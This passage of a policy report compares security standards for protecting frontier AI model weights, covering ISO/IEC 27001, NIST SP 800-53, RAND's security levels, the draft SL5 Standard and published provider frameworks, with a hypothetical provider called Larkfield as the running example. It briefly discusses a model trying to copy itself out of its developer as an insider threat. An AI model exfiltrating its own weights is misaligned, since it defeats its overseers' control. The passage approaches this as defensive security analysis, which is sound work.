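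The register of copies is an example. Under Annex A 5.9, a company could list its weights in one line as "AI models". CM-12 is much closer to the Code, because it requires an organisation to document where certain information is, which machines store and process it, and who has access to those machines. But CM-12 leaves a blank for the organisation to name the information covered, and Larkfield would have to fill it in with "model weights, including unfinished and compressed versions". NIST also warns that virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, are hard to track because the network can't detect them when they are not in use. A search of Larkfield's network could miss a copy of the weights on a virtual machine that an engineer had switched off.

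A provider could fill some of the other blanks with figures from RAND's report. SP 800-53 lets each organisation decide how quickly to install security updates. At SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, RAND suggests installing critical updates within two days on staff devices and within seven days on the systems that run the company's services. SP 800-53 also lets each organisation decide how often to repeat background checks, and RAND suggests every six months for staff who can access the weights.

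None of the general standards contains anything like RAND's limits on outgoing data. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights, but only on servers that release less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For Larkfield's 2-terabyte model, that is 20 gigabytes a year. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day, which might look strict to an ordinary auditor, would let out more than 180 times as much. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief will compress the weights to half a byte each, which would reduce Larkfield's limit to 5 gigabytes a year. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

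Published tables that match one standard with another can save time, but they are easy to misread. NIST offers one for SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 and warns readers not to "assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables". In *Mapping Table for CUI requirement*, an older table for SP 800-171, an asterisk marks each ISO measure that doesn't fully satisfy the intent of its NIST counterpart. According to *international information security standards*, which reproduces an older NIST appendix, a few ISO measures correspond only to an optional addition to a NIST measure, not to the measure itself. A company could therefore have the ISO measure in place and still lack the basic NIST one.

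### RAND's links to government standards

RAND cites US government documents at every security level. From SL1 to SL4, it asks companies to reach successive stages of the Zero Trust Maturity Model, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes. The table shows the main standards that RAND adds from SL2 upwards.

| RAND's level | Standard | What the standard is for |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | Writing software with fewer security flaws |
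| SL3 | SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and later CMMC Level 3 | Protecting sensitive information held by government contractors |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Approving cloud services for the American government's most sensitive unclassified data |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret and compartmented information | Protecting classified intelligence |

Following SP 800-171 is not enough for a provider to claim SL3, because RAND lists it as only one of dozens of measures at that level. Two of the others, which SP 800-171 does not require, are a limit of 20 people who can copy the weights and two layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. RAND also stresses that its levels are not a standard and that it refers to outside standards only to help companies judge how much security a set of measures provides.

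Some of these references are out of date. When RAND published its report in 2024, the US Defense Department was still working on Level 3 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking contractors. The department finished its rule later that year and based Level 3 on SP 800-171 plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172. FedRAMP has replaced the name "High" with "Class D", according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. The new classes describe how thoroughly a cloud service must prove its security rather than how secure it is.

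Level numbers also don't match across standards. RAND's SL3 includes the measures of CMMC Level 3 and much more, but it does not correspond to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3 (a standard for encryption devices) or Level 3 of SLSA (a scheme for checking how a supplier built its software). RAND first calls for SLSA Level 3 at SL4. A provider that writes "our systems meet Level 3" should therefore say which standard it means.

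### The Berkeley profile

Few general standards have a version for model developers. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote one at the University of California, Berkeley, titled *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They recommend using it with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. The framework and the international standard both cover AI risks in general, from biased answers to assistance with weapons, so neither can replace a catalogue of security measures.

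The profile covers the protection of model weights under Measure 2.7, the part of NIST's framework that deals with security and resilience. The January 2025 version added resources on the subject. But Measure 2.7 is not among the high-priority steps that the profile treats as the minimum for every developer, so a company could truthfully claim to meet that minimum without using the profile's guidance on weights.

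The profile's advice on record keeping is more directly useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer document which safeguards it considered, how it weighed them and why it chose the ones it did. If Larkfield replaces one of the Code's measures with another, it can use this record in the justification it must give the AI Office. They also recommend that developers publish much of the record, but would allow them to leave out details such as security flaws, especially if auditors can see the omitted details.

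### What a certificate leaves open

Suppose Larkfield has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate whose scope is "the operation and support of the Larkfield Chat service". Larkfield writes in its Model Report that it "is certified to ISO/IEC 27001". This is true, but the certificate doesn't cover most of the places where the weights could be stolen.

RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, use by its own staff, public access through the company's servers, and use on a customer's premises. The chat service belongs to the fourth. The certificate doesn't cover the training cluster (the linked machines that train the model), where Larkfield keeps the 360 versions it saved during training. It also doesn't cover the research servers where engineers make smaller versions, or the coding assistant that only Larkfield's staff use. A thief who takes the finished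 model from the training cluster gets the same weights that the chat service runs on. RAND makes the general point that good security around one copy doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

Larkfield may have had honest reasons for choosing a narrow scope. A wider scope makes certification slower and more expensive, and the customers who asked for the certificate cared only about the chat service. SOC 2 reports can be just as narrow. An auditor may also leave out the work of a company's suppliers, which in Larkfield's case would exclude the landlord's guards and technicians. A reader should therefore ask for the exact scope, the list of sites and the names of any excluded suppliers. If the scope leaves out the training cluster, Larkfield should say so in the Model Report and give other evidence of the cluster's security.

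Even a certificate for the whole company would not show that its security is good enough, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets each company decide how much risk to accept. Suppose Larkfield estimates that a theft has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost it $200 million. A measure that halves the chance would save Larkfield an average of $2 million a year. If the measure costs $5 million a year, Larkfield can reasonably decide against it, and the certification body would have no reason to object. But if the theft would also cause $2 billion of harm to other people, the measure would prevent an average of $20 million of that harm each year. RAND considers it reasonable for companies to set their own requirements when they mainly bear the losses themselves, but a company would not bear most of the losses from the theft of a dangerous model.

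The standard gives Larkfield a way to correct this. Companies must identify what regulators and other outsiders require of them, and Larkfield could include its Security Goal at this step. It would then treat any risk that leaves the goal unmet as unacceptable, whatever the cost to Larkfield itself. The certification body would have to check Larkfield's decisions against that rule, and the AI Office would learn much more from the certificate.

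The Security Goal is also needed because none of these standards describes an attacker as precisely as the Code does. SP 800-172 comes closest with its advanced persistent threats, but it doesn't specify the size of their teams or budgets. An ISO or SOC 2 auditor can confirm that Larkfield reviews its accounts and encrypts its disks, but doesn't have to consider whether the attackers in its Security Goal could get past both. By contrast, ISA/IEC 62443, a series for industrial control systems, grades security partly by the attacker's skills and resources, and RAND cites it as an example of a more specific approach.

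### The case for reuse

The main argument for using general standards is that they save work. If Larkfield exports its list of accounts every six months and records a decision on each, it can show the same file to its ISO auditor, its SOC 2 auditor, the AI Office and, from 2028, the auditor that Illinois requires. Without a shared standard, each of them might want the information in a different format, which would leave staff less time to look for intruders.

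Reuse also makes it easier to find auditors. Many know ISO/IEC 27001 or SP 800-53, but few have examined how a company protects model weights. An experienced auditor can test logins, staff records and door locks with little extra training, so the few specialists can focus on the servers that run the model.

Even the strictest proposals for AI build on general standards. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote their draft requirements for RAND's highest security level as an overlay on SP 800-53. They chose this approach because high-security organisations have long used SP 800-53, companies that already follow it can easily adopt the additions, and an overlay shows only what is new. They expect a company at that level to also need most of the measures in existing high-security standards. SP 800-53 had no direct equivalent for their secure construction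 rules, so they took those from the standards for American intelligence facilities.

The savings have limits because auditors often test only a sample, which is good for finding common failures but likely to miss rare ones. If an auditor picks 25 of Larkfield's 5,000 accounts at random, the chance that the sample includes the one forgotten test account is 0.5%. Larkfield should therefore ask the auditor to check every account that can reach the weights.

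General auditors may also not know what to look for. They might accept a register that lists the full model but omits a compressed version a quarter of its size, without realising that the smaller file is nearly as valuable to a thief.

Standards can also fall behind the threats. Nine years passed between the last two editions of ISO/IEC 27001, but NIST can move much faster. According to *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, NIST published the draft changes for release 5.2.0 on 22 July 2025, took comments for two weeks and issued the final version on 27 August. Those changes followed an executive order and dealt with only a few entries, so a new set of measures for model weights would probably take longer.

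A provider can get most of the benefit of a standard, without misleading anyone, if it reports on each measure separately. For its register of copies, Larkfield might write:

Larkfield follows entry CM-12 of NIST SP 800-53, release 5.2.0, for all model weights, including unfinished and compressed versions. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers only the chat service. Larkfield's own security team checked its register of weight copies at the training sites on 3 March 2027, found two unregistered copies, and deleted them the same day. No outside auditor has checked the register there, but Larkfield has asked one to do so by September.

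This entry shows the AI Office which version of the standard Larkfield used, who checked each site, and that the training sites still need an outside check. Writing only "certified to ISO/IEC 27001" would be more impressive but would leave out these details.

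## Security standards written for AI developers

A company that follows SP 800-53 has to work out for itself that an entry about "information" applies to a compressed copy of its weights. Several newer documents are written specifically about AI, so companies can skip that step. The strictest is the SL5 Standard, whose first draft (version 0.1, March 2026) describes how a company could protect its models from the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort of security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

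### The SL5 Standard

The draft is an overlay that adapts SP 800-53 for AI. It reprints entries word for word, fills in some of the blanks that NIST leaves to each organisation, and adds guidance on applying each entry to AI. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, so a company could meet every entry and still fall well short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.

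In the draft, the attacker is in RAND's top category, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The target is a company close to automating AI research, which might gain more from models that do research for it than from models it sells.

This assumption helps explain the most drastic requirement, which is that the machines used to develop, train and run the protected models must have no connection to any outside network. Customers couldn't reach a model on these machines, so the company couldn't offer it as an online chatbot. The company may connect its own offices and data centres to the isolated network over encrypted links, but each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

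Inside this network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller groups of machines that run only code the company has tested and signed, so engineers can't write and try out code there. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Larkfield trains one model in two data centres, so it would have to move all the training to one of them or send encrypted drives between them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this rule may make training across several sites infeasible.

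The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have radio shielding, interlocking doors that control entry, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. The draft sorts staff into five levels by how close their work brings them to the weights, and only people at the top level may enter without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Every visit by the landlord's technicians would therefore take up the time of Larkfield's most trusted employees.

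Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, must protect the weights even if an intruder controls the rest of the server. Each chip must keep its own keys, stop the server from reading its protected memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, and run only signed code. When the draft came out, the chips on sale did not do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the memory protection depended on the server's main processor.

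The draft is also more specific than the Code about training data. All data from outside stays in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review at least a sample of the data flagged. The company records which version of the screening tool checked which data. If Larkfield later learned of a new kind of poisoned document, it could use this record to identify which data to screen again.

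### Two entries in detail

The table shows how the overlay changes two entries and which records a company could then produce. The draft does not list these records, but they follow from its requirements.

| | SC-7(10), on data leaving the system | PS-3, on screening staff |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's text | Prevent exfiltration (the removal of data without permission), and test this at intervals the organisation chooses | Screen people before they get access, and again under conditions and at intervals the organisation chooses |
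| The SL5 change | Hardware must cap how much data can leave each weight enclave, at a rate that makes theft of the weights infeasible | Repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, after a move to a more sensitive job, and when monitoring raises a concern |
| Records | The calculation behind the cap, the device's settings, daily totals of outgoing data, and dated attempts to exceed the cap | Each person's level, the dates of the last and next screening, and the reason for any early one |

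An auditor could check the PS-3 records in an afternoon, because the overlay specifies the screening intervals. These intervals are surprisingly long, though. RAND suggests repeating background checks every six months for staff with access to weights even at SL3, two levels lower. The SL5 draft relies partly on continuous monitoring between screenings, but a company that cites it should explain why it chose the longer interval.

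The entry on outgoing data leaves more for the company to decide, because it gives no figure for the cap or for how often to test it. Suppose Larkfield wants a theft of its 2-terabyte model to take at least five years, even if the thief compresses the weights to 500 gigabytes. The cap would be about 0.27 gigabytes a day, or 25 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. It would still let out 100 gigabytes a year, 20 times the limit in RAND's option for researchers who may run any code on the weights. Because an attacker at this level can wait, five years is long enough only if the model will no longer be worth stealing by then.

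Thiergart and colleagues point out that a cap this low works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than the model. To save capacity, they suggest that the company could remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or send out only the outline of an experiment and have a weaker model outside write the details.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can keep out spies trained by a leading state, and think companies may need government help. They don't know whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker, or whether any long-distance network link is safe from such a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They also ask how to screen staff in other countries, and how far privacy laws in California and Illinois allow a company to monitor its employees.

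Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the rules, whereas an official would do this for a government facility. A company's certificate would give the AI Office little more than its own word, so a provider would need an outside inspection to make the certificate convincing.

Like the Code, the draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but it contains no measures specific to that threat. Isolation and capped output would help, but a provider would still have to explain separately how else it protects against its own models.

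### NIST's documents on AI

Of NIST's security documents for AI developers, SP 800-218A is the oldest and the most useful to a provider today. Issued in final form in July 2024, it adapts NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI and other powerful models. It covers the code, training data, weights and settings that go into a model. It tells developers to keep weights separate from training data, limit access to the weights and monitor them for changes. It suggests encryption, digital signatures and approval by more than one person as further protection. Developers should also analyse data for signs of poisoning before training on it, and record where a model and its components came from.

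These recommendations would support several entries in a Model Report, including the register of copies and the check of training data. But SP 800-218A covers only development, so Larkfield needs other guidance for the servers that run its finished model for customers.

NIST is also writing its own overlays on SP 800-53 for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, four for organisations that use or adapt AI and one for developers. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of components such as training data and model weights. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order, so the project appears as COSAiS in older documents and COSIS in newer ones.

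The developer overlay could become the obvious document to use alongside the Code's list of measures. DHInsights reports that the overlay will match entries in SP 800-53 with the material in SP 800-218A. By late October 2026, though, NIST had listed only a concept paper for the whole project and an annotated outline of the overlay on predictive AI (systems that, for example, score loan applications). NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

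Once published, the overlays may assume that an organisation already has many security measures in place. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes the "moderate" set of SP 800-53 measures, although NIST has invited other suggestions. If the developer overlay does the same, a provider could not show much by citing the overlay alone and would also have to document the SP 800-53 measures.

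The third NIST project applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its preliminary draft from December 2025, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers three subjects: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first is about protecting a model, but the third could help a provider whose Security Goal includes attackers with AI agents. According to NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, working sessions in April and May 2026 dealt with the profile's contents, technical detail and usability. A provider could use the draft as a checklist of subjects, but would have to supply the measures and the proof itself because the draft describes outcomes.

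### ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 42001

ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and is based on the British government's voluntary code on AI security. Its 13 principles apply from a system's design to its disposal and cover data, models, prompts and the software around them.

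Its requirements on records are unusually concrete. A developer that trains on public data must document where the data came from and how it was obtained and used. For a web page, the record should include the address and the date of collection. The standard requires this because poisoned data is often discovered only after training, if at all. Developers must also keep an audit trail of the system's design and publish hashes of any model components they share. Larkfield could use these rules almost unchanged for the sources in its data record. They would help less with its weights, because a baseline for every kind of AI developer doesn't explain how to stop ten professionals with EUR 1 million.

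ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It is structured like ISO/IEC 27001, and companies can be certified against it. To comply, a company assesses its AI risks and the effects of its systems on people, and justifies the measures it chooses. The standard's list of measures includes records of data sources, event logs, technical documentation, and an inventory of data, tools and computing resources.

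ISO/IEC 42001 covers security alongside other concerns such as fairness and transparency. A certificate can show that Larkfield has someone in charge of AI risk and a process for reviewing it. It provides very little evidence about whether a thief could copy the model's weights, but customers who read "certified for AI" may easily assume that the weights are protected.

### Where the European harmonised standards stand

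None of the documents described so far is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, including EN 304 223, which is a European standard. A standard becomes harmonised only after the EU's Official Journal publishes its reference. The Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards, and the work has gone slowly. In October 2025 they agreed to let a draft skip its final vote if the consultation on it went well, and to leave the remaining comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure".

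One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to it, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. The standard's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence - Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), describes it as primarily for companies that offer high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), another standard in the series, was still a draft under consultation in May.

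The draft cybersecurity standard in this series, prEN 18282, is also for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) states that it supports Article 15(5) of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attack. Consultation on the draft opened on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. The reference to EN 18286 appeared about 11 weeks after that standard's planned publication date. If the gap is similar for prEN 18282, its reference would appear in spring 2027.

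The draft's title could mislead a model provider into waiting for it. Even if it became a harmonised standard, it would bring a presumption of conformity under Article 15(5), not under Article 55, which contains the duty to protect general-purpose models with systemic risk. It also leaves out conventional computer and network security, so it would omit many of the controls that stop criminals with a stolen password. Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard for their security duty, and none of these drafts will provide one.

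Parts of the draft could still help them. It devotes separate clauses to preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning, and another to testing how well a system resists it. Its final clause lists what to document:

- the circumstances in which the system operates
- its vulnerabilities
- the threats to it
- the resulting risks
- the technical measures and their tests
- the instructions for use

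A company that can't reasonably adopt a technique may use an alternative if it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation. The Code has a similar rule, so a provider that sells both models and high-risk systems could record its alternatives under both rules in the same way.

In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the bodies that write the standards more open. The standards bring a presumption of conformity, so outsiders have good reason to want to know who shaped them.

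### What a provider can cite today

| Document | Author | Status in December 2026 | Assets | Use in a Model Report today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard | SL5 Task Force | Preliminary draft | Weights, research, software, data going into models and their output | Guidance for a Security Goal that includes states |
| SP 800-218A | NIST | Final | Code, data and weights during development | Guidance on weights and data |
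| Overlay for AI developers | NIST | Planned | Data, weights and settings | None yet |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft | Components of AI systems | A checklist of subjects |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Published | Data, models, prompts and software | A standard for data records and basic security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Published | AI systems and the resources behind them | Evidence of how the company manages AI |
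| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft | High-risk AI systems | Ideas for testing against poisoned data |

Larkfield could cite any of the published documents in its Model Report and, with more caution, the drafts. It could sensibly use SP 800-218A for weights and EN 304 223 for training data, and add individual entries from the SL5 draft, such as the hardware cap, wherever its Security Goal requires more. It should state which version of the draft it used, because a preliminary draft may change substantially. It should not claim to be "SL5 compliant", since the current draft covers only part of that level and nobody outside the company would have checked the claim.

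### Slower research or a late start

The main objection to the highest standards is that they would slow down the companies that adopt them. A researcher who can now test an idea in minutes would have to wait for someone to review and sign her code before it could run on the weights. Large training runs would have to fit in one building or depend on drives carried between buildings. If only one company accepted these limits, a competitor with weaker security could overtake it and end up with the more dangerous model.

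High standards could also protect large companies from competition, because much of the cost of meeting them is the same whatever a company earns. If a secure site cost $500 million, it would take 2.5% of a year's revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion, but all of it for a company with sales of $500 million. If a regulator treated SL5 as the normal level of care, only a handful of firms would be able to do the most advanced work.

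The people who write standards also have interests of their own. The acknowledgments in the SL5 draft list two employees of Irregular, along with security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular has a commercial interest in such standards. These contributors have knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but their interests are a reason to seek the views of smaller developers before any government adopts the text.

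Thiergart and colleagues reply that a company can't add these protections quickly. Chip designers need to know the security requirements before they finish a design, and a data centre without shielding is hard to rebuild while it is running. The Task Force therefore wants leading companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Under this plan, a company could build the site and order the chips now but keep working as usual until its models became dangerous enough. The draft also applies the strictest rules only to models above a threshold, so a small company with a weaker model wouldn't have to follow them.

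This reply is convincing on timing but weaker on cost, because a company has to pay for the building whether or not it ever needs it, and smaller firms would find that hardest to afford. Public money could help, and one of the priorities Gekker and colleagues list is public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. The threshold is also a weak point, since each company sets its own and could set it high enough to avoid the expense.

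Documenting an early start would take less effort than making one. Larkfield could state in its Framework which SL5 entries take longest to put in place, when it would have to begin each one, and what it has done so far. A signed contract for a site or a written request to a chip manufacturer would be modest evidence, but it would show when the work was done.

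## What providers have published about their security

Providers give regulators most of their security documentation in confidence, so outsiders have to judge providers' security by what they publish. Some companies have published engineering goals with dates, and others only a sentence or two. None of the documents compared here contains everything the Code requires providers to tell the AI Office.

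### Who has signed and who has published

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign some without signing the others. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects evidence from policy documents, quotes part of the Commission's list of signatories as of April 2026. The names include Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. A company that signed doesn't necessarily have to give the AI Office a Model Report, because the security commitments apply only to models with systemic risk.

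Signing the Code and publishing a framework are separate decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. By then, 20 companies had promised to publish one, 16 of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The list includes Meta, which rejected the Code, but not Mistral AI, which signed it.

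### What five companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one framework written to meet legal requirements and another that is voluntary. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of good practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its California framework and the public summary of its EU one, while its older Preparedness Framework is voluntary. California can penalise a company for not following its legal framework, but Anthropic made many of its most specific security promises in voluntary documents.

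The table covers OpenAI's legal framework and four voluntary documents from Anthropic: its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a May 2025 report on its "ASL-3" protections, and an October 2024 list of planned measures that Anthropic (2026) still has on its website. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
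|---|---|---|
| Latest document | Policy of July 2026, goals of October 2026 | Framework of May 2026 |
| Attackers named | Non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state | None |
| Security level | ASL-3 for its own models; roughly RAND's SL4 as advice to the whole industry for more dangerous ones | None |
| Specific measures | Approval by two people, caps on outgoing data, only approved software on staff computers | Encryption, approval by several people, logging, sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections |
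| Standards cited | ISO 27001 and SLSA, in the 2024 plan | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701; SOC 2 Type II |
| Outside review | Reviewers for some of its Risk Reports; a roughly yearly check that it followed its own procedures | ISO 27001 certification, SOC 2 audits and other outside assessments |
| What it withholds | Details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets | Whatever the full EU framework contains beyond this summary |

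OpenAI's list of standards includes ISO 27018 and 27701, but these cover personal data, so they add little about how the company protects model weights from theft.

The other three companies' frameworks are older. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code with the versions in the next table. It also has columns for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but lists no framework for any of them.

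| Company and document | Attackers named | Security level | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Those in RAND's categories | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | Raise security as models reach set levels of capability |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | None | Enough security to stop them stealing critical information about its models |
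| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | None | None | Limit access to risky models to a small team and protect them from hacking |

Google DeepMind's framework is the most useful of the three to an auditor, because RAND's report explains what each security level involves. xAI names an attacker but not the attacker's budget, so the attacker could be one skilled criminal or a gang with EUR 1 million. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and its framework treats security mainly as protection for models it considers too risky to release. At the highest risk level, Meta promises protection only as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so it could use cost to justify weak protection for its most dangerous model.

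### OpenAI's summary beside the Code

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which explains how its practices fit them. It describes testing before release, outside testers and labels for AI-generated content. It gives no details about protecting model weights and refers readers to the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers security in two of its 20 pages.

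Those two pages follow the Code closely in structure. OpenAI groups its measures under four headings that match four of the Code's five groups, and covers general security in the text above them. The entries are much less specific than the Code's.

| The Code's measure | What OpenAI has published | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with at least 256-bit security | Encryption in storage and in transit | Its strength, and who can use the keys |
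| Access reviews at least every six months | "Regular review" of access | How often |
| Limits on outgoing data | A rate limit on access through interfaces | The size of the limit, and who can lift it |
| Outside security reviews | Red-teaming, penetration tests, audits and a certificate | Which systems they covered, and which attackers the testers imitated |
| Register of weight copies | Nothing | Whether one exists |
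| Confidential computing | Nothing | Whether OpenAI uses it |
| Check of training data for tampering | Training data listed as a critical asset | Whether OpenAI checks it |

OpenAI may have these measures even though its published list omits them. It calls the list "non-exhaustive", and the AI Office receives the full Framework and the Model Reports.

A more serious omission is that OpenAI doesn't state how secure a model must be at any of its nine risk tiers. There are three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. At the third cyber tier, for example, a model can break into well-defended systems on its own, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it would protect a model's weights better once the model reached that tier.

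OpenAI has also described one of the Code's exemptions more broadly than the Code does. It says the six-monthly update to a Model Report is unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, whereas the Code's exemption also mentions propensities and affordances. If a move to a less secure data centre counts as a change in affordances, OpenAI's wording would let it skip an update that the Code requires. However, OpenAI promises a separate update whenever something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, which should include a serious drop in security.

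### Commitments that Anthropic has changed

Anthropic keeps a changelog for its policy and an archive of its old goals, so outsiders can trace how its security promises have changed. The table lists the main cases in which Anthropic narrowed, loosened, delayed or only partly met a promise.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | It excluded all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state | The dangers of models at this level depend little on theft by insiders |
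| February 2026 | It stopped promising to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever competitors did | If one careful company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace |
| May 2026 | It postponed a study of extremely secure research environments from 15 May to 30 September | It moved staff and money to more general security improvements |
| October 2026 | It called the study broadly complete, though it had done little on physical security | It gave priority to other work |

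The first change had a large effect, though it altered only a few words. Anthropic argued that biological attacks become more likely when many people can use a model without safeguards, and that people are more likely to get that access by tricking the public version than by theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But one of those employees could give everyone a copy without safeguards by posting the weights online. The change also leaves a wider gap in security if "sophisticated insider" includes managers at the cloud companies whose machines hold the weights.

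If Anthropic used its ASL-3 definition as its Security Goal, that goal would fall short of the Code's minimum, which includes all insiders. Anthropic's confidential Framework may well cover a wider group of attackers.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security roughly in line with SL4 is one of the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. The company still makes some conditional promises. For example, if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

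The reasoning is somewhat convincing for weight security. A spy who finds one company too well defended can steal a similar model from another, so expensive protection at a single company may prevent few thefts. It is much less convincing when the well-defended company's model is clearly the best, because the spy then has no good substitute.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and it recommends SL4 to the industry once models can do this. Its own main programme of security improvements is due by 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the items. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models exist, but by its own dates, the models could arrive months before the improvements are in place.

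Because a company that publishes no deadlines can't publicly miss one, it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic breaks more commitments than its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study of all 12 published frameworks, found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. It also noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes what it changed and why.

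### A vague promise and a checkable one

Describing the security of its most advanced models, OpenAI says, "Access is tightly managed, environments are continuously monitored". These claims are too vague to test. Monitoring by a single camera might satisfy the second, and OpenAI could still call access tightly managed if 500 people could read the weights.

In May 2026, Anthropic promised to complete "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" for its secure research environment by 30 September. The promise, still recorded in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, is specific enough for readers to check whether it was met. The project was also supposed to simulate isolated networks with matching physical security. In October, Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and built prototypes but had not focused on physical security. Readers could compare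 this report with the original goal and see what was missing.

A promise can be checkable without improving security. An inventory, for example, doesn't prevent theft. Anthropic also judged its own success, and few outsiders could inspect the prototypes. The most useful commitments describe a defence that someone can test. Anthropic's two-person approval rule comes close, because an auditor could ask one engineer to try to copy the weights without a second person's approval. To make the rule fully checkable, Anthropic would have to state which copies it covers and who can override it.

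### METR's template

METR's template for the Code shows how a company could write such commitments. Anyone may copy and adapt it without permission. Its security section opens with ready-made text that restates the Code's rules on which models need protection and for how long. The company then has to fill in:

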